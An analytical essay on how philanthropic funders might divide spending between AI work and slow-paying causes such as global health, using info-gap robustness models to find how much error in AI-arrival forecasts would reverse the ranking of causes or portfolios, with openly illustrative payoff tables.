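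A more moderate version of the undercutting claim is that AI removes 50–90% of a cause's expected value rather than all of it. This is more plausible, but no single percentage suits every cause. For example, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does modest good while few people know how to make such weapons, but much more if AI supplies the missing knowledge.

AI work can also outrank a cause whose value does not depend on the arrival date. A project worth 2 at every arrival date loses nothing when AI arrives early, but it is still a worse use of money than AI work worth 9. A funder could therefore reject all three arguments and still give most of the budget to AI work on the grounds that it does more good.

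### Quick-paying and slow-paying work

The arrival date matters much less to a charity that hands out bednets than to one that helps build a health ministry. A net lasts about three years, so most of its benefit comes before AI arrives unless AI arrives very soon. *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, written by someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity, says AGI timelines don't matter to that work from day to day. A comment on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* says that saving a life might do more good if AI is coming, because the person saved could live longer and better.

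*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* addresses funders of global health and animal welfare, and models how much they should spend on fast and slow projects. Pain relief is fast because it helps immediately and has little effect afterwards. Better schooling and animal welfare laws are slow because their benefits last for many years. In one example, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run if AI does not interrupt the benefits. Moving the median arrival date from 2040 to 2030 raised the optimal spending on fast projects.

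The post also suggests that most of the best projects in global health and animal welfare are slow. If so, the arrival date matters more to many funders outside AI than the bednet case implies. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, a grantmaker who works on alternatives to meat argues that these funders have not prepared for AI, despite at least a 50% chance that it arrives within one to six years.

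### Payoff profiles for the worked example

The example compares AI work only with causes whose benefits come slowly. A cause with quick benefits, such as bednets, would have nearly the same value whatever the arrival date. The values below are per unit of spending.

| Cause | By about 2030 | 2031–2038 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Slow-paying other causes | 1 | 2 | 3 |

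The figures for AI work are tlevin's multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3, each multiplied by three to give whole numbers. Only their ratio comes from a source. The figures for other causes are invented, based on the assumption that a slow project achieves more if it has longer to work. AI work is ahead by 9 to 1 if AI arrives early and by 3 to 2 if it arrives in the middle period, but behind by 1 to 3 if it arrives later or never. The last column probably overstates the value of AI work, because research on controlling a technology that never arrives may be worth almost nothing.

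The table requires two strong assumptions. One is a common unit of value. Coefficient Giving has such a unit for global health and wellbeing. It currently requires a dollar to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which it treats as equivalent to saving a year of healthy life for $100. There is no comparable agreement on how many years of healthy life equal a small reduction in extinction risk. Cotton-Barratt avoided this problem by comparing only different kinds of work on existential risk.

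The choice of unit determines whether the arrival date affects the ranking. AI work would rank above the slow causes in every period if it were worth more than three times the table's value, and below them in every period if it were worth less than a ninth of the table's value. In either case, no forecast error could reverse the ranking. These limits are a factor of 27 apart, but people who disagree about how much future generations matter could easily differ by more than that.

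The other assumption is constant returns, meaning that the last pound spent on a cause does as much good as the first. In practice, returns usually diminish because funders take the best opportunities first. As part of its expansion in 2026, Coefficient Giving halved the good it requires from each dollar spent on global health and wellbeing. GiveWell lowered its threshold by a quarter.

Diminishing returns favour mixed portfolios even when the forecast is exactly right. Suppose the funder knows that AI will arrive in the middle period, when AI work is worth 3 and other causes are worth 2. With constant returns, the whole budget should go to AI work. If returns are instead logarithmic and a share $x$ of the budget goes to AI work, the next pound does good in proportion to $3/x$ there and $2/(1-x)$ elsewhere. The funder should move money until the two are equal, which happens at $x = 0.6$,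 with 60% of the budget going to AI work and 40% to other causes.

The example assumes constant returns. This is a fair approximation for a funder whose budget is small compared with the total spending on each cause, because its grants hardly change what opportunities remain, but it is a poor one for a funder as large as Coefficient Giving. Any advantage the example shows for a mixed portfolio therefore comes from protection against forecast error. Diminishing returns would give a large funder a further reason to mix.

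## Measuring forecast error and finding where the cause ranking reverses

Under the starting forecast of (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), a unit of spending on AI work has an expected value of 0.20 × 9 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.50 × 1 = 3.2. The same spending on other causes whose benefits arrive slowly has an expected value of 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 = 2.3, so AI work leads by 0.9. Most of the payoffs are invented, so this lead is an illustration and not evidence about real causes. If early arrival is less likely than forecast, the lead shrinks, and a large enough error reverses the ranking.

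The size of that error depends only on the gap between the two causes. Subtracting the payoffs of other causes from those of AI work gives a gap of 8 if AI arrives by about 2030, 1 if it arrives in 2031–2038, and −2 if it arrives later or never. If a forecast gives the three periods probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the expected gap is

$$8p_1 + p_2 - 2p_3 = 10p_1 + 3p_2 - 2$$

The right-hand side, which uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, shows how much the ranking depends on early arrival. Any forecast that gives more than a 20% chance of arrival by about 2030 puts AI work ahead, whatever its probabilities for later dates. The starting forecast gives exactly 20%, so the first term cancels the 2 and the whole lead of 0.9 comes from the middle period.

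In this example, moving probability from any period to an earlier one widens AI work's lead. The ranking can therefore reverse only if AI arrives later than expected.

### Both causes face the same forecast

One arrival distribution determines the value of both causes, so an analyst who treats their errors as independent can get badly wrong answers.

Suppose a second AI project is worth 8, 2 and 0 in the three periods, exactly 1 less than the original AI work in each, so no forecast could rank it higher. An analyst who calculates the two expected values separately might still wrongly conclude that a small forecast error could reverse the ranking. If 6.25 percentage points of probability move from the first period to the last for the original work, and from the last to the first for the second project, both have an expected value of 2.7. But these movements contradict each other, because AI's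 early arrival cannot be both less likely and more likely than the funder thought.

Comparing the two causes' worst cases leads to a similar mistake. If up to 15 percentage points of probability can move between periods, the expected values of AI work and other causes can each fall to 2.0. But AI work falls to 2.0 when early arrival is less likely than the forecast implies, and other causes do so when it is more likely, so the two are not equal under either forecast.

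Troffaes and Gosling (2012), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, used a comparison that avoids both mistakes. They asked how many animals in an imported herd of 250 an inspector should test when nobody knows the probability of infection. In their info-gap analysis, the inspector sets a limit on the expected cost and picks the number of tests that keeps the cost within that limit over the widest range of infection probabilities. With a limit of 3 million, the best choice was to test 10 animals, which met the limit for any infection probability up to about 0.15%.

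They also compared the options directly, defining one number of tests as dominating another if it has the lower expected loss under every probability distribution the analyst allows. By this standard, AI work dominates other causes at a horizon of uncertainty $h$ if the expected gap is positive under every forecast within $h$ of the starting one. The reversal distance is the horizon at which the smallest of those gaps reaches zero.

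The sets of forecasts must be nested, and the set at $h = 0$ must contain only the starting forecast. Many families of sets meet these conditions, so the analyst still has to decide what counts as a large error.

### Replacing part of the forecast

The mixing model keeps a share $1 - h$ of the starting forecast $\tilde{p}$ and replaces the rest with any arrival distribution $r$:

$$U(h) = \{(1-h)\,\tilde{p} + h\,r : r \text{ is any arrival distribution}\}$$

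At $h = 0.1$, for example, the forecast keeps nine tenths of each original probability, and the remaining tenth of the total probability can be distributed in any way. The sets are nested because a forecast that replaces 10% of the original forecast also counts as replacing 20%, with half of the replacement being a copy of the original. At $h = 1$, the whole original forecast can be replaced, so the set contains every possible distribution.

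Statisticians have used this model since the 1960s for data in which a small share of observations may come from an unknown source. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) mention another reading in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, in which $h$ is the probability that the source of information is unreliable. For a funder, this would be the chance that the forecaster's whole approach is mistaken and the forecast therefore provides no information about when AI will arrive.

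The worst case is easy to find. If a payoff profile $v$ has an expected value of $E[v]$ under the starting forecast, the part that remains contributes $(1-h)E[v]$. The replacement contributes $h$ times its own expected value, which is lowest when it puts all its probability on the worst-paying period. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the set in a way that makes this plain. Its corners are the distributions that give the entire replaced share to a single outcome, and an expected value always reaches its minimum at a corner. The worst-case expected value is therefore

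$$(1-h)\,E[v] + h \min v$$

Chen and colleagues give the equivalent formula for losses, where the worst case is the largest loss instead of the smallest payoff. With $h = 0.1$, the worst case for AI work on its own is 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.98.

For the gap between the causes, the starting value is 0.9 and the lowest payoff is −2. The causes are equal in the worst case when

$$(1-h) \times 0.9 - 2h = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad h = \frac{0.9}{2.9} \approx 0.31$$

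At this point the funder has replaced 31% of the starting forecast with certainty that AI will arrive after 2038 or never. The resulting distribution is about (0.138, 0.207, 0.655), and both causes are worth 2.52. On the unreliable-source reading, AI work stays ahead if the forecast has less than a 31% chance of being worthless, even if a worthless forecast always means that AI will arrive after 2038 or never.

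### Moving probability between periods

The transfer model lets up to $h$ of probability move from some periods to others. The funder might have given early arrival 20% when it deserved only 15%, and put the missing 5 points in a later period. The model contains every forecast whose total variation distance from the starting forecast is at most $h$:

$$U(h) = \left\{p : \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \tilde{p}_i| \le h\right\}$$

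The factor of one half is there because each transfer lowers one period's probability and raises another's by the same amount. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) defines total variation distance as the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. So at $h = 0.05$, the probability of any statement about the arrival period, such as "by 2030" or "not between 2031 and 2038", can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points.

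Moving a small amount of probability $d$ from one period to another changes the expected value by $d$ times the difference between their payoffs. The most damaging transfer takes probability from the best-paying period and gives it to the worst-paying one, so the worst-case expected value is

$$E[v] - h\,(\max v - \min v)$$

This formula holds only until all the probability in the highest-payoff period has been moved. After that, the period with the next-highest payoff must supply the rest, and each further point moved lowers the expected payoff by less. Chen and colleagues describe the transfer model as deleting the most favourable probability and adding the same amount to the worst outcome. This gives a formula that holds for any $h$ up to 1. The expected payoff is $1 - h$ times the average payoff of the probability that remains after the highest-payoff $h$ is deleted, plus $h \min v$.

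For AI work alone at $h = 0.1$, the worst case is 3.2 − 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 2.4. For the gap between the causes, the best payoff is 8 and the worst is −2, so every percentage point that moves from early to late arrival reduces the lead by 0.1. The causes are equal when

$$0.9 - 10h = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad h = 0.09$$

The first period holds 20 points of probability, more than the 9 that need to move, so the simple formula still applies. Moving 9 points from the first period to the third gives the forecast (0.11, 0.30, 0.59). AI work is then worth 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.59 = 2.48, and other causes are worth 0.11 + 0.60 + 1.77 = 2.48, which confirms the result.

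Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013), in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, solved this problem in general. They derived the worst-case payoff at a given distance and the smallest distance at which the expected payoff falls to a chosen level. Setting that level to a gap of zero gives the reversal distance. Their formula gives 0.18 for this example instead of 0.09, because their definition of total variation distance leaves out the factor of one half and counts each transferred point twice. A funder who takes a total variation figure from another study should check whether it includes that factor.

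The figure of 9 points applies only to the most damaging transfer. If probability moves from the first period to the middle one, each point reduces the lead by 0.07, and the causes are equal after a transfer of about 13 points. If it moves from the middle period to the last, the causes are equal only after a transfer of 30 points, all of the middle period's probability. A funder with limited time to check the forecast should therefore focus on the chance of arrival by about 2030. Lowering that chance from 20% to 11% is enough to reverse the ranking if the lost probability moves to the period after 2038.

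### Stretching the time to arrival

Most forecasters describe errors in years rather than in shares of a distribution, and a funder can judge an error in years more easily than an error of 0.09 in total variation. A stretch model multiplies every waiting time in the starting forecast by the same factor $k$. If $k = 2$, a 20% chance of arrival within five years becomes a 20% chance of arrival within ten, and the median moves from 12 years away to 24. The set $U(h)$ contains every stretch with $k$ between $1/(1+h)$ and $1+h$, so at $h = 0$ it contains only the starting forecast.

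Differences between real forecasts give this model some support. Ord's essay for Forethought shows three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Ord observes that the three curves had the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts. If the truth differs from Ord's forecast in the way these forecasts differ from each other, a stretch is a natural measure of the error.

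A stretch requires a full curve, whereas the worked example has only three probabilities. One convenient choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This produces an early peak and a long tail of late dates, as in Ord's own curve. Two figures are enough to fix it. Counting from early 2026, Ord's median of 2038 is 12 years away, and Ord gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years. These imply a standard deviation of 1.04 for the logarithm. After a stretch by $k$, the chance that AI arrives within $t$ years is

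$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\left(t/(12k)\right)}{1.04}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Setting $t = 5$ gives the probability of the first period. Setting $t = 12$ gives the first two combined.

The expected gap falls to zero at a stretch of about 1.39. The probabilities are then about 0.124, 0.253 and 0.623, and both causes are worth 2.50. The median wait rises from 12 years to between 16 and 17, which moves the median year from 2038 to about 2042–43. The ranking therefore reverses if every wait is more than about 39% longer than in Ord's forecast, which at the reversal point is an error of less than five years in the median.

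The lognormal curve fits Ord's forecast well at the early end and badly at the late end. Its 10% point is 3.2 years away, close to Ord's 3, but its 90% point is about 45 years away, compared with Ord's 100. The curve also gives no probability to AI never arriving.

These faults make almost no difference to the reversal. After a stretch of 1.39, the chance of arrival within five years equals the original chance within 3.6 years, and the chance within 12 years equals the original chance within 8.7 years. Both original chances come from the part of the curve before Ord's median, so the late tail does not affect the calculation. The exact shape of the early part also matters little. Drawing straight lines between Ord's figures of 10% by three years, 20% by five and 50% by 12 gives a reversal at a stretch of 1.38.

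A more serious weakness is that the stretch model tests only one kind of mistake. A forecaster can misjudge the next five years even when the median is right. Suppose AI has an even chance of arriving by 2038, as Ord thinks, but the chance of arrival by about 2030 is only 7% instead of 20%, with the other 13 percentage points moved to the middle period. The two causes are then equal, but the median is unchanged, so a funder who checked only whether 2038 was a reasonable median would miss the error.

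The stretch model also leaves out forecasts that a cautious funder might want to include. Someone who cannot decide between Ord's forecast and one with doubled waiting times could reasonably adopt an equal blend of the two, but no single stretch can produce that blend because it has a wider shape than any member of the family. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, argues that under deep uncertainty an analyst cannot exclude combinations of the possibilities, and gives this as a reason why most info-gap models include every blend of their members. The mixing and transfer models include these blends.

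### Why 0.31 and 0.09 are not comparable

A mixing error is the share of the forecast that the funder replaces, while a transfer error is the amount of probability that moves to a different period. Because the two numbers measure different things, comparing them doesn't show that the ranking is more than three times as robust under mixing as under transfer.

When the funder replaces 31% of the starting forecast with late arrival, the forecast moves only about 0.16 on the transfer scale, because half of the replaced probability was already in the last period. The rest comes from the earlier periods, about 6 percentage points from the first and 9 from the middle.

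The error in the transfer model's reversal forecast, (0.11, 0.30, 0.59), also looks much larger on the mixing scale. The forecast cuts the chance of early arrival by 45%, from 0.20 to 0.11. The mixing model first cuts all three periods by the same proportion, so a 45% cut in one period requires discarding 45% of the whole forecast. The replacement forecast then restores the middle period to 0.30. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, the size of an error on the mixing scale is the largest proportional cut it makes in the probability of any event.

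The table gives the forecast at which each model makes the causes equal, and measures its distance from the starting forecast on both scales.

| Model | By about 2030 | 2031–2038 | Later or never | Mixing scale | Transfer scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0.138 | 0.207 | 0.655 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Transfer | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.590 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Stretch | 0.124 | 0.253 | 0.623 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

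Each scale has its smallest value in the row of its own model, because that row shows the reversal nearest by that model's measure. For the same forecast and payoffs, the transfer model's reversal distance is never larger than the mixing model's. Replacing a share $h$ of a forecast moves at most $h$ of probability, so at any given $h$ the transfer set contains the whole mixing set and its worst case is at least as bad. We therefore can't infer anything about how fragile the ranking is from 0.09 being smaller than 0.31.

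Ben-Haim's notes give another model of an uncertain distribution, in which each probability can be wrong by at most a fraction $h$ of itself. In this example it gives the same reversal distance as mixing, 0.31, because at least half of the starting forecast is in the last period, which can therefore gain all the probability that the earlier periods lose without exceeding its fractional limit. The two models can differ for other forecasts. The fractional model also has a drawback for AI forecasting, because a period that starts with zero probability stays at zero however large $h$ becomes. If a forecaster had ruled out arrival before 2030, the model would not allow for that being a mistake.

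Ben-Haim advises choosing the smallest family of sets that is consistent with what the analyst knows. A funder who trusts the shape of Ord's curve but doubts its pace has a reason to use the stretch model. Someone who suspects that the forecast gives the wrong probability to early arrival, but doesn't know how the rest of the forecast should change to compensate, would do better with the transfer model. One objection to the method is that the answer can depend on which model the analyst chooses.

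Past forecast revisions are easiest to compare with the transfer scale, because the change in one event's probability is a lower limit on the total variation distance between the old and new forecasts. The AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions changed one event's probability by between 7 and more than 37 percentage points, so an error of 9 points would not be unusual. But those revisions moved towards earlier arrival, which would increase the lead of AI work, whereas this funder needs to know whether Ord's 20% is too high. Recent forecasters have more often erred by expecting progress too late, which is mildly reassuring.

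### What happens if AI work pays the same in every period

The value of AI work falls from 9 to 1 across the three periods because this work is assumed to have the most leverage if AI arrives early. The evidence for this assumption is weak, especially for funders. Removing it shows how much of the danger from forecast error comes from it.

Suppose AI work is worth 3 in every period, and other causes are still worth 1, 2 and 3. The expected value of AI work is then 3 under any forecast. The expected value of other causes is 2.3 under the starting forecast and at most 3 under any other, so no error in the timeline can make AI work rank below them. The two are equal only if the forecast puts all its probability on AI arriving after 2038 or never, which would require moving 50 percentage points of probability or, under the mixing model, replacing the entire forecast.

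With flat payoffs, AI work leads by only 0.7, compared with 0.9 in the original example, yet no forecast error can reverse the ranking. With a flat payoff of 2.5, the lead is only 0.2, but the reversal distance under transfer is 0.10, slightly more than in the original.

| AI work's payoffs | Lead under the starting forecast | Reversal distance, mixing | Reversal distance, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
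| 9, 3, 1 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.7 | Never behind | Never behind |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The transfer formula explains these results. When the period with the largest gap has enough probability that can be moved to the period with the smallest, the reversal distance is the lead divided by the difference between those two gaps. In the original example that difference is 10, of which 8 comes from the fall in the value of AI work and 2 from the rise in the value of other causes. Most of the ranking's sensitivity to the arrival date therefore comes from the leverage assumption. With a flat payoff of 2.5, the difference shrinks to 2, so even a small lead can withstand a fairly large error.

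The second row of the table uses an early multiplier of 2 instead of 3, the lower end of the adjustment based on Taylor and MacAskill's estimates. This cuts the early payoff from 9 to 6 and the lead by two thirds. An error of about 4 percentage points can then reverse the ranking.

If the early payoff falls to 4.5, the two causes are equal even with no forecast error, and below that other causes are ahead. This could easily apply to a large funder. If money has the most leverage when AI arrives around 2035, the early payoff should be below the middle payoff of 3, so AI work would be worth less than 2.0, compared with 2.3 for other causes. Later arrival would make AI work look even worse to this funder, who would need to worry about AI arriving early instead. Error in the common unit of value also matters, because AI work loses its lead if its true payoffs are only 72% of the assumed ones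 in every period.

The reversal distance also depends on how finely the funder divides the dates. Suppose the funder splits the last period into a 45% chance that AI arrives after 2038 and a 5% chance that it never arrives. AI work might do especially badly if AI never arrives, with a gap of −5, compared with about −1.67 if it arrives late. The weighted average of the two gaps is still −2, so the lead under the starting forecast remains 0.9. But the worst outcome is now −5, which lowers the reversal distance to 0.15 under mixing and 0.07 under transfer.

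Both models would be useless if losses had no upper limit. Chen and colleagues warn that replacing even a tiny share of the forecast can then make the worst case infinitely bad. A funder who believes that the benefits of slow causes keep growing without limit until transformative AI arrives would find a reversal distance of zero, however strong the evidence for early arrival. Treating "later or never" as one period with a fixed payoff avoids this, but the reversal distances then depend partly on a judgement about how much a slow cause could achieve in a world that AI never transforms.

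## How much forecast error AI-heavy and diversified portfolios can withstand

A portfolio fails if its expected value falls below the performance target, $R$, the lowest expected value the funder will accept. A forecast error can therefore reverse the ranking of the two causes without making a portfolio fail.

The worked example compares an AI-heavy portfolio, with 90% of the budget on AI work and 10% on other causes whose benefits come slowly, with a diversified portfolio that gives half to each. Each portfolio's payoff is the weighted average of the two causes' payoffs. If AI arrives by about 2030, for instance, a unit of spending in the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. The expected values use the starting forecast of (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) from Ord's essay for Forethought.

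| Portfolio | By about 2030 | 2031–2038 | Later or never | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-heavy | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 3.11 |
| Diversified | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.75 |

These figures and everything calculated from them are again only illustrative. The AI-heavy portfolio leads by 0.36 if the forecast is right. Both portfolios do worst if AI arrives after 2038 or never, and the AI-heavy one then does much worse than the diversified one.

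### Where a target could come from

Sometimes the law sets the target. In Harp and Vesselinov's study of a contaminated aquifer, the target was the legal limit on the chemical in the town's water. They distinguish a required goal like this from a desired one, such as a stricter health standard that residents would like to meet. Ben-Haim also mentions the break-even return that a policy for managing other people's money may require, and minimums set by an organisation's stakeholders. Similarly, a philanthropic funder might have promised its donors that their money would do at least as much good as a gift to a well-known charity.

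Funders who want to do as much good as possible may still have a minimum they would accept, though they might deny it. Ben-Haim argues in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that people who talk about maximising often turn out to need something less. The owner of a firm may want it to last as long as possible but would be satisfied with another 40 years. Stockbrokers advertise that they maximise their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of having beaten other brokers.

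Some funders publish their own minimum, a cost-effectiveness bar that a grant must clear. As of May 2026, GiveWell's bar was 6 times its benchmark, down from 8 times earlier in the year (GiveWell, 2026). The benchmark is the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day, counting only the increase in what they consume. GiveWell sets the bar at the level where it expects to have enough money for every opportunity above it (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). It estimated that the lower bar might allow about $90 million in additional grants in 2026.

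Coefficient Giving's bar for global health and wellbeing has moved further. According to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the bar was about 2,100 in 2023 and about 2,000 in December 2025, in the organisation's own units. Coefficient Giving halved the bar to about 1,000 in July 2026 and estimated that the new bar equalled about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale.

GiveWell's use of its bar is somewhat like satisficing, because its cost-effectiveness estimates are mainly for deciding whether a programme clears the bar, and much less for ranking the programmes that do. But GiveWell compares the bar with its best estimate for each grant, whereas an info-gap target must still be met when the estimate is wrong. A grant estimated at exactly 6 times the benchmark clears the bar, but any unfavourable error would put it below. This is less of a problem in practice because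 most of GiveWell's estimates are well above 6.

A bar also applies to one grant at a time, while $R$ applies to the whole portfolio. With a bar of 2.5, the funder in the example would reject grants to other causes, which have an expected value of 2.3. The diversified portfolio would still exceed a target of 2.5, even though half of it goes to those causes.

Neither of these bars covers AI work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes AI safety funding that was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. It mentions grants that are clearly above the organisation's bar but doesn't give a figure for it. Because this leaves no real target to use in the example, the calculations below use several values of $R$.

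### The robustness horizon of each portfolio

Under the mixing model, in which the funder replaces a share $h$ of the starting forecast, a portfolio with expected value $E$ has a worst-case value of $(1-h)E + h\min$, where $\min$ is its payoff in its worst period. Setting this equal to $R$ and solving for $h$ gives the robustness horizon:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{E - R}{E - \min}$$

The largest forecast error a portfolio can withstand is its margin over the target under the starting forecast, divided by what the funder would lose if the entire forecast were wrong in the most damaging way. With a target of 2.3, the AI-heavy portfolio has a margin of 0.81 and could lose 1.91, so it can withstand an error of 0.81/1.91 = 0.42. The diversified portfolio has a smaller margin, 0.45, but could lose only 0.75, so it can withstand an error of 0.60.

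| Target, $R$ | AI-heavy | Diversified |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.58 | 1 (never fails) |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2.7 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3.0 | 0.06 | Already failing |

The diversified portfolio always meets a target of 2.0 because it yields at least 2 in every period. It misses a target of 3.0 even if the forecast is exactly right.

A horizon of 0.07 is a very small error, smaller than any forecaster could claim to rule out. With an error that size, the chance of arrival by about 2030 falls from 20% to just under 19%, the chance for the middle period falls from 30% to 28%, and the chance of later arrival or none rises to about 53%. The AI-heavy portfolio meets the same target of 2.7 until the chance of early arrival falls to about 16% and the chance of late arrival or none rises to about 61%.

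These horizons apply only to expected value. The AI-heavy portfolio's actual payoff will be 8.2, 2.9 or 1.2. Even if Ord's forecast is perfect, there is a 50% chance that the payoff will be 1.2, far below every target in the table. A promise to donors about actual results would be much harder to keep than one about expected value, and only the lowest payoff in the portfolio's row would matter.

A graph of the robustness horizon against the target slopes downwards, because a more ambitious target leaves less room for error. *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) describes the slope of this curve as the cost of robustness, which is how much performance the decision-maker must give up to tolerate a little more error. Tolerating the replacement of another 10% of the forecast means lowering the target by about 0.19 for the AI-heavy portfolio, but by only 0.075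 for the diversified one.

Each curve reaches zero when the target equals the expected value, at 3.11 for the AI-heavy portfolio and 2.75 for the diversified one.

Some funders may find it easier to judge how wrong the forecast could be than to set a target. They can choose an error on the curves and read off each portfolio's worst-case expected value. Ben-Haim takes this approach with a system that detects contamination along a river. The designer might require the system to work even if the estimate of how steeply contamination varies between measuring sites is wrong by 50%, and then choose enough sites to meet that requirement. For an error of 0.2, the worst-case expected value is 2.73 for the AI-heavy portfolio and 2.60 for the diversified one. For an error of 0.5, the figures are about 2.16 and 2.38, so the diversified portfolio is ahead.

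### Why the curves cross at the reversal distance

The two portfolios have the same worst-case value when

$$3.11 - 1.91h = 2.75 - 0.75h$$

This gives $h \approx 0.31$ and a target of about 2.52. The AI-heavy portfolio can withstand more error than the diversified portfolio when the target is above 2.52, and less when it is below.

The mixing model's reversal distance was also 0.31, and the two portfolios' curves must meet at that error. There, the forecast most damaging to AI work's lead makes both causes worth 2.52, so any portfolio of the two is also worth 2.52. The same forecast is the worst one for each portfolio, because late arrival is the worst case for both portfolios as well as for AI work's lead.

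The portfolios differ by 40 percentage points in the share they give to AI work, so the expected gap between them is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Their worst-case values converge by 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.16 per unit of error, so they meet at an error of 0.36/1.16. The 0.4 cancels, leaving the reversal distance, 0.9/2.9, or about 0.31.

Under the transfer model, which moves up to $h$ of probability between periods, the worst-case value is $3.11 - 7h$ for the AI-heavy portfolio and $2.75 - 3h$ for the diversified one, until the first period has lost all of its 20 percentage points. The curves cross at $h = 0.09$, which is again the reversal distance, and at a target of 2.48, which is again the value of both causes at that distance. With a target of 2.3, the AI-heavy portfolio tolerates a transfer of about 12 percentage points and the diversified one tolerates 15. With a target of 2.7, they tolerate about 6 and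 2 points, respectively.

The choice of error model therefore makes little difference to which of these two portfolios is more robust. For a funder with a target of 2.5, the more robust portfolio depends on the model, but the two are almost equally robust under either one.

For a portfolio without AI work, the worst case is instead that AI arrives early. Its expected value is 2.3, but it is worth only 1 if AI arrives by about 2030, so its worst-case value under mixing is $2.3 - 1.3h$. This is lower than the AI-heavy portfolio's worst-case value for every $h$ from 0 (no error) to 1 (the forecast is completely replaced). A funder who dropped AI work entirely because timelines are uncertain would therefore have a less robust portfolio than one who spent 90% on it.

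### Early arrival, late arrival and the one-third portfolio

The errors that forecasters have recently found would raise the value of both main portfolios. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the last period to the first, a shift within the range of the AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions, changes the forecast to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The AI-heavy portfolio is then worth 4.51 and the diversified one 3.35, while a portfolio with no AI work falls to 1.9. AI arriving sooner than expected is therefore a risk mainly for funders with little or no AI work in their portfolios.

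The payoffs determine how much AI work is enough to remove that worry. If a share $x$ of the budget goes to AI work, the portfolio's payoff is $1 + 8x$ for early arrival, $2 + x$ for the middle period and $3 - 2x$ for late arrival or none. The worst case is early arrival when $x$ is below one seventh, the middle period when $x$ is between one seventh and one third, and late arrival or none when $x$ is above one third.

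With an AI share of exactly one third, the payoff is 3.67 if AI arrives in the first period and 2.33 if it arrives in the middle or last period. This is the only split that guarantees an actual payoff of at least 2.33, whatever the forecast and whenever AI arrives. A larger AI share lowers the payoff if AI arrives in the last period, and a smaller share lowers it if AI arrives in the middle period.

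| Share on AI work | Expected value | Lowest payoff | Horizon at $R = 2.4$ | Horizon at $R = 2.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.00 | Already failing | Already failing |
| One third | 2.60 | 2.33 | 0.75 | Already failing |
| Half (diversified) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 90% (AI-heavy) | 3.11 | 1.20 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| All | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The horizons in the table use the mixing model. With this model and constant returns, the one-third portfolio is the most robust of all possible splits for targets between 2.33 and 2.52. Above 2.52, putting everything into AI work is the most robust choice, until the target reaches 3.2, which no split can meet.

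The most robust share for AI work jumps from one third to everything because returns are constant. For any split with at least a third on AI work, shifting another pound to AI work changes the worst-case value by the same amount. That change is positive for errors below 0.31 and negative for errors above it, so the worst-case value is highest with everything on AI work in the first case and only a third in the second. An equal split is therefore never the single most robust choice. Diminishing returns would give the funder a reason to stop somewhere in between.

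For targets below 2.33, several splits can be perfectly robust. Any portfolio with between 12.5% and 50% on AI work always yields at least 2.0, so a funder with that target cannot use robustness to choose among them. The funder can instead choose the equal split, which has the highest expected value among these portfolios.

The transfer model changes the best split for modest targets. A portfolio with one fifth on AI work yields 2.6 if AI arrives early, 2.2 in the middle period and 2.6 if it arrives late or never. Moving probability between the first and last periods doesn't change this portfolio's expected value, whereas such shifts are the transfer model's most damaging errors for portfolios with more on AI work. With a target of 2.4, the one-fifth portfolio tolerates a transfer of 20 points, compared with 15 for the one-third portfolio. One third is the most robust split only for targets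 between about 2.43 and 2.48, and one fifth is better for targets between 2.33 and about 2.43.

Changing the leverage assumption affects the AI-heavy portfolio more than the one-third portfolio. If the payoff of AI work under early arrival is 6 instead of 9, the AI-heavy portfolio's expected value falls from 3.11 to 2.57, and its robustness horizon at a target of 2.3 falls from 0.42 to 0.20. The curves of the two main portfolios then cross at a target of about 2.39. The one-third portfolio's floor stays at 2.33 because early arrival was never its worst case. The early payoff is one of the least reliable figures in the example, but it affects this floor only if it is below 5. Changes to the other payoffs can also move the floor. If AI work were worth nothing under late arrival, for example, the highest floor would be 2.25, with a quarter of the budget on AI work.

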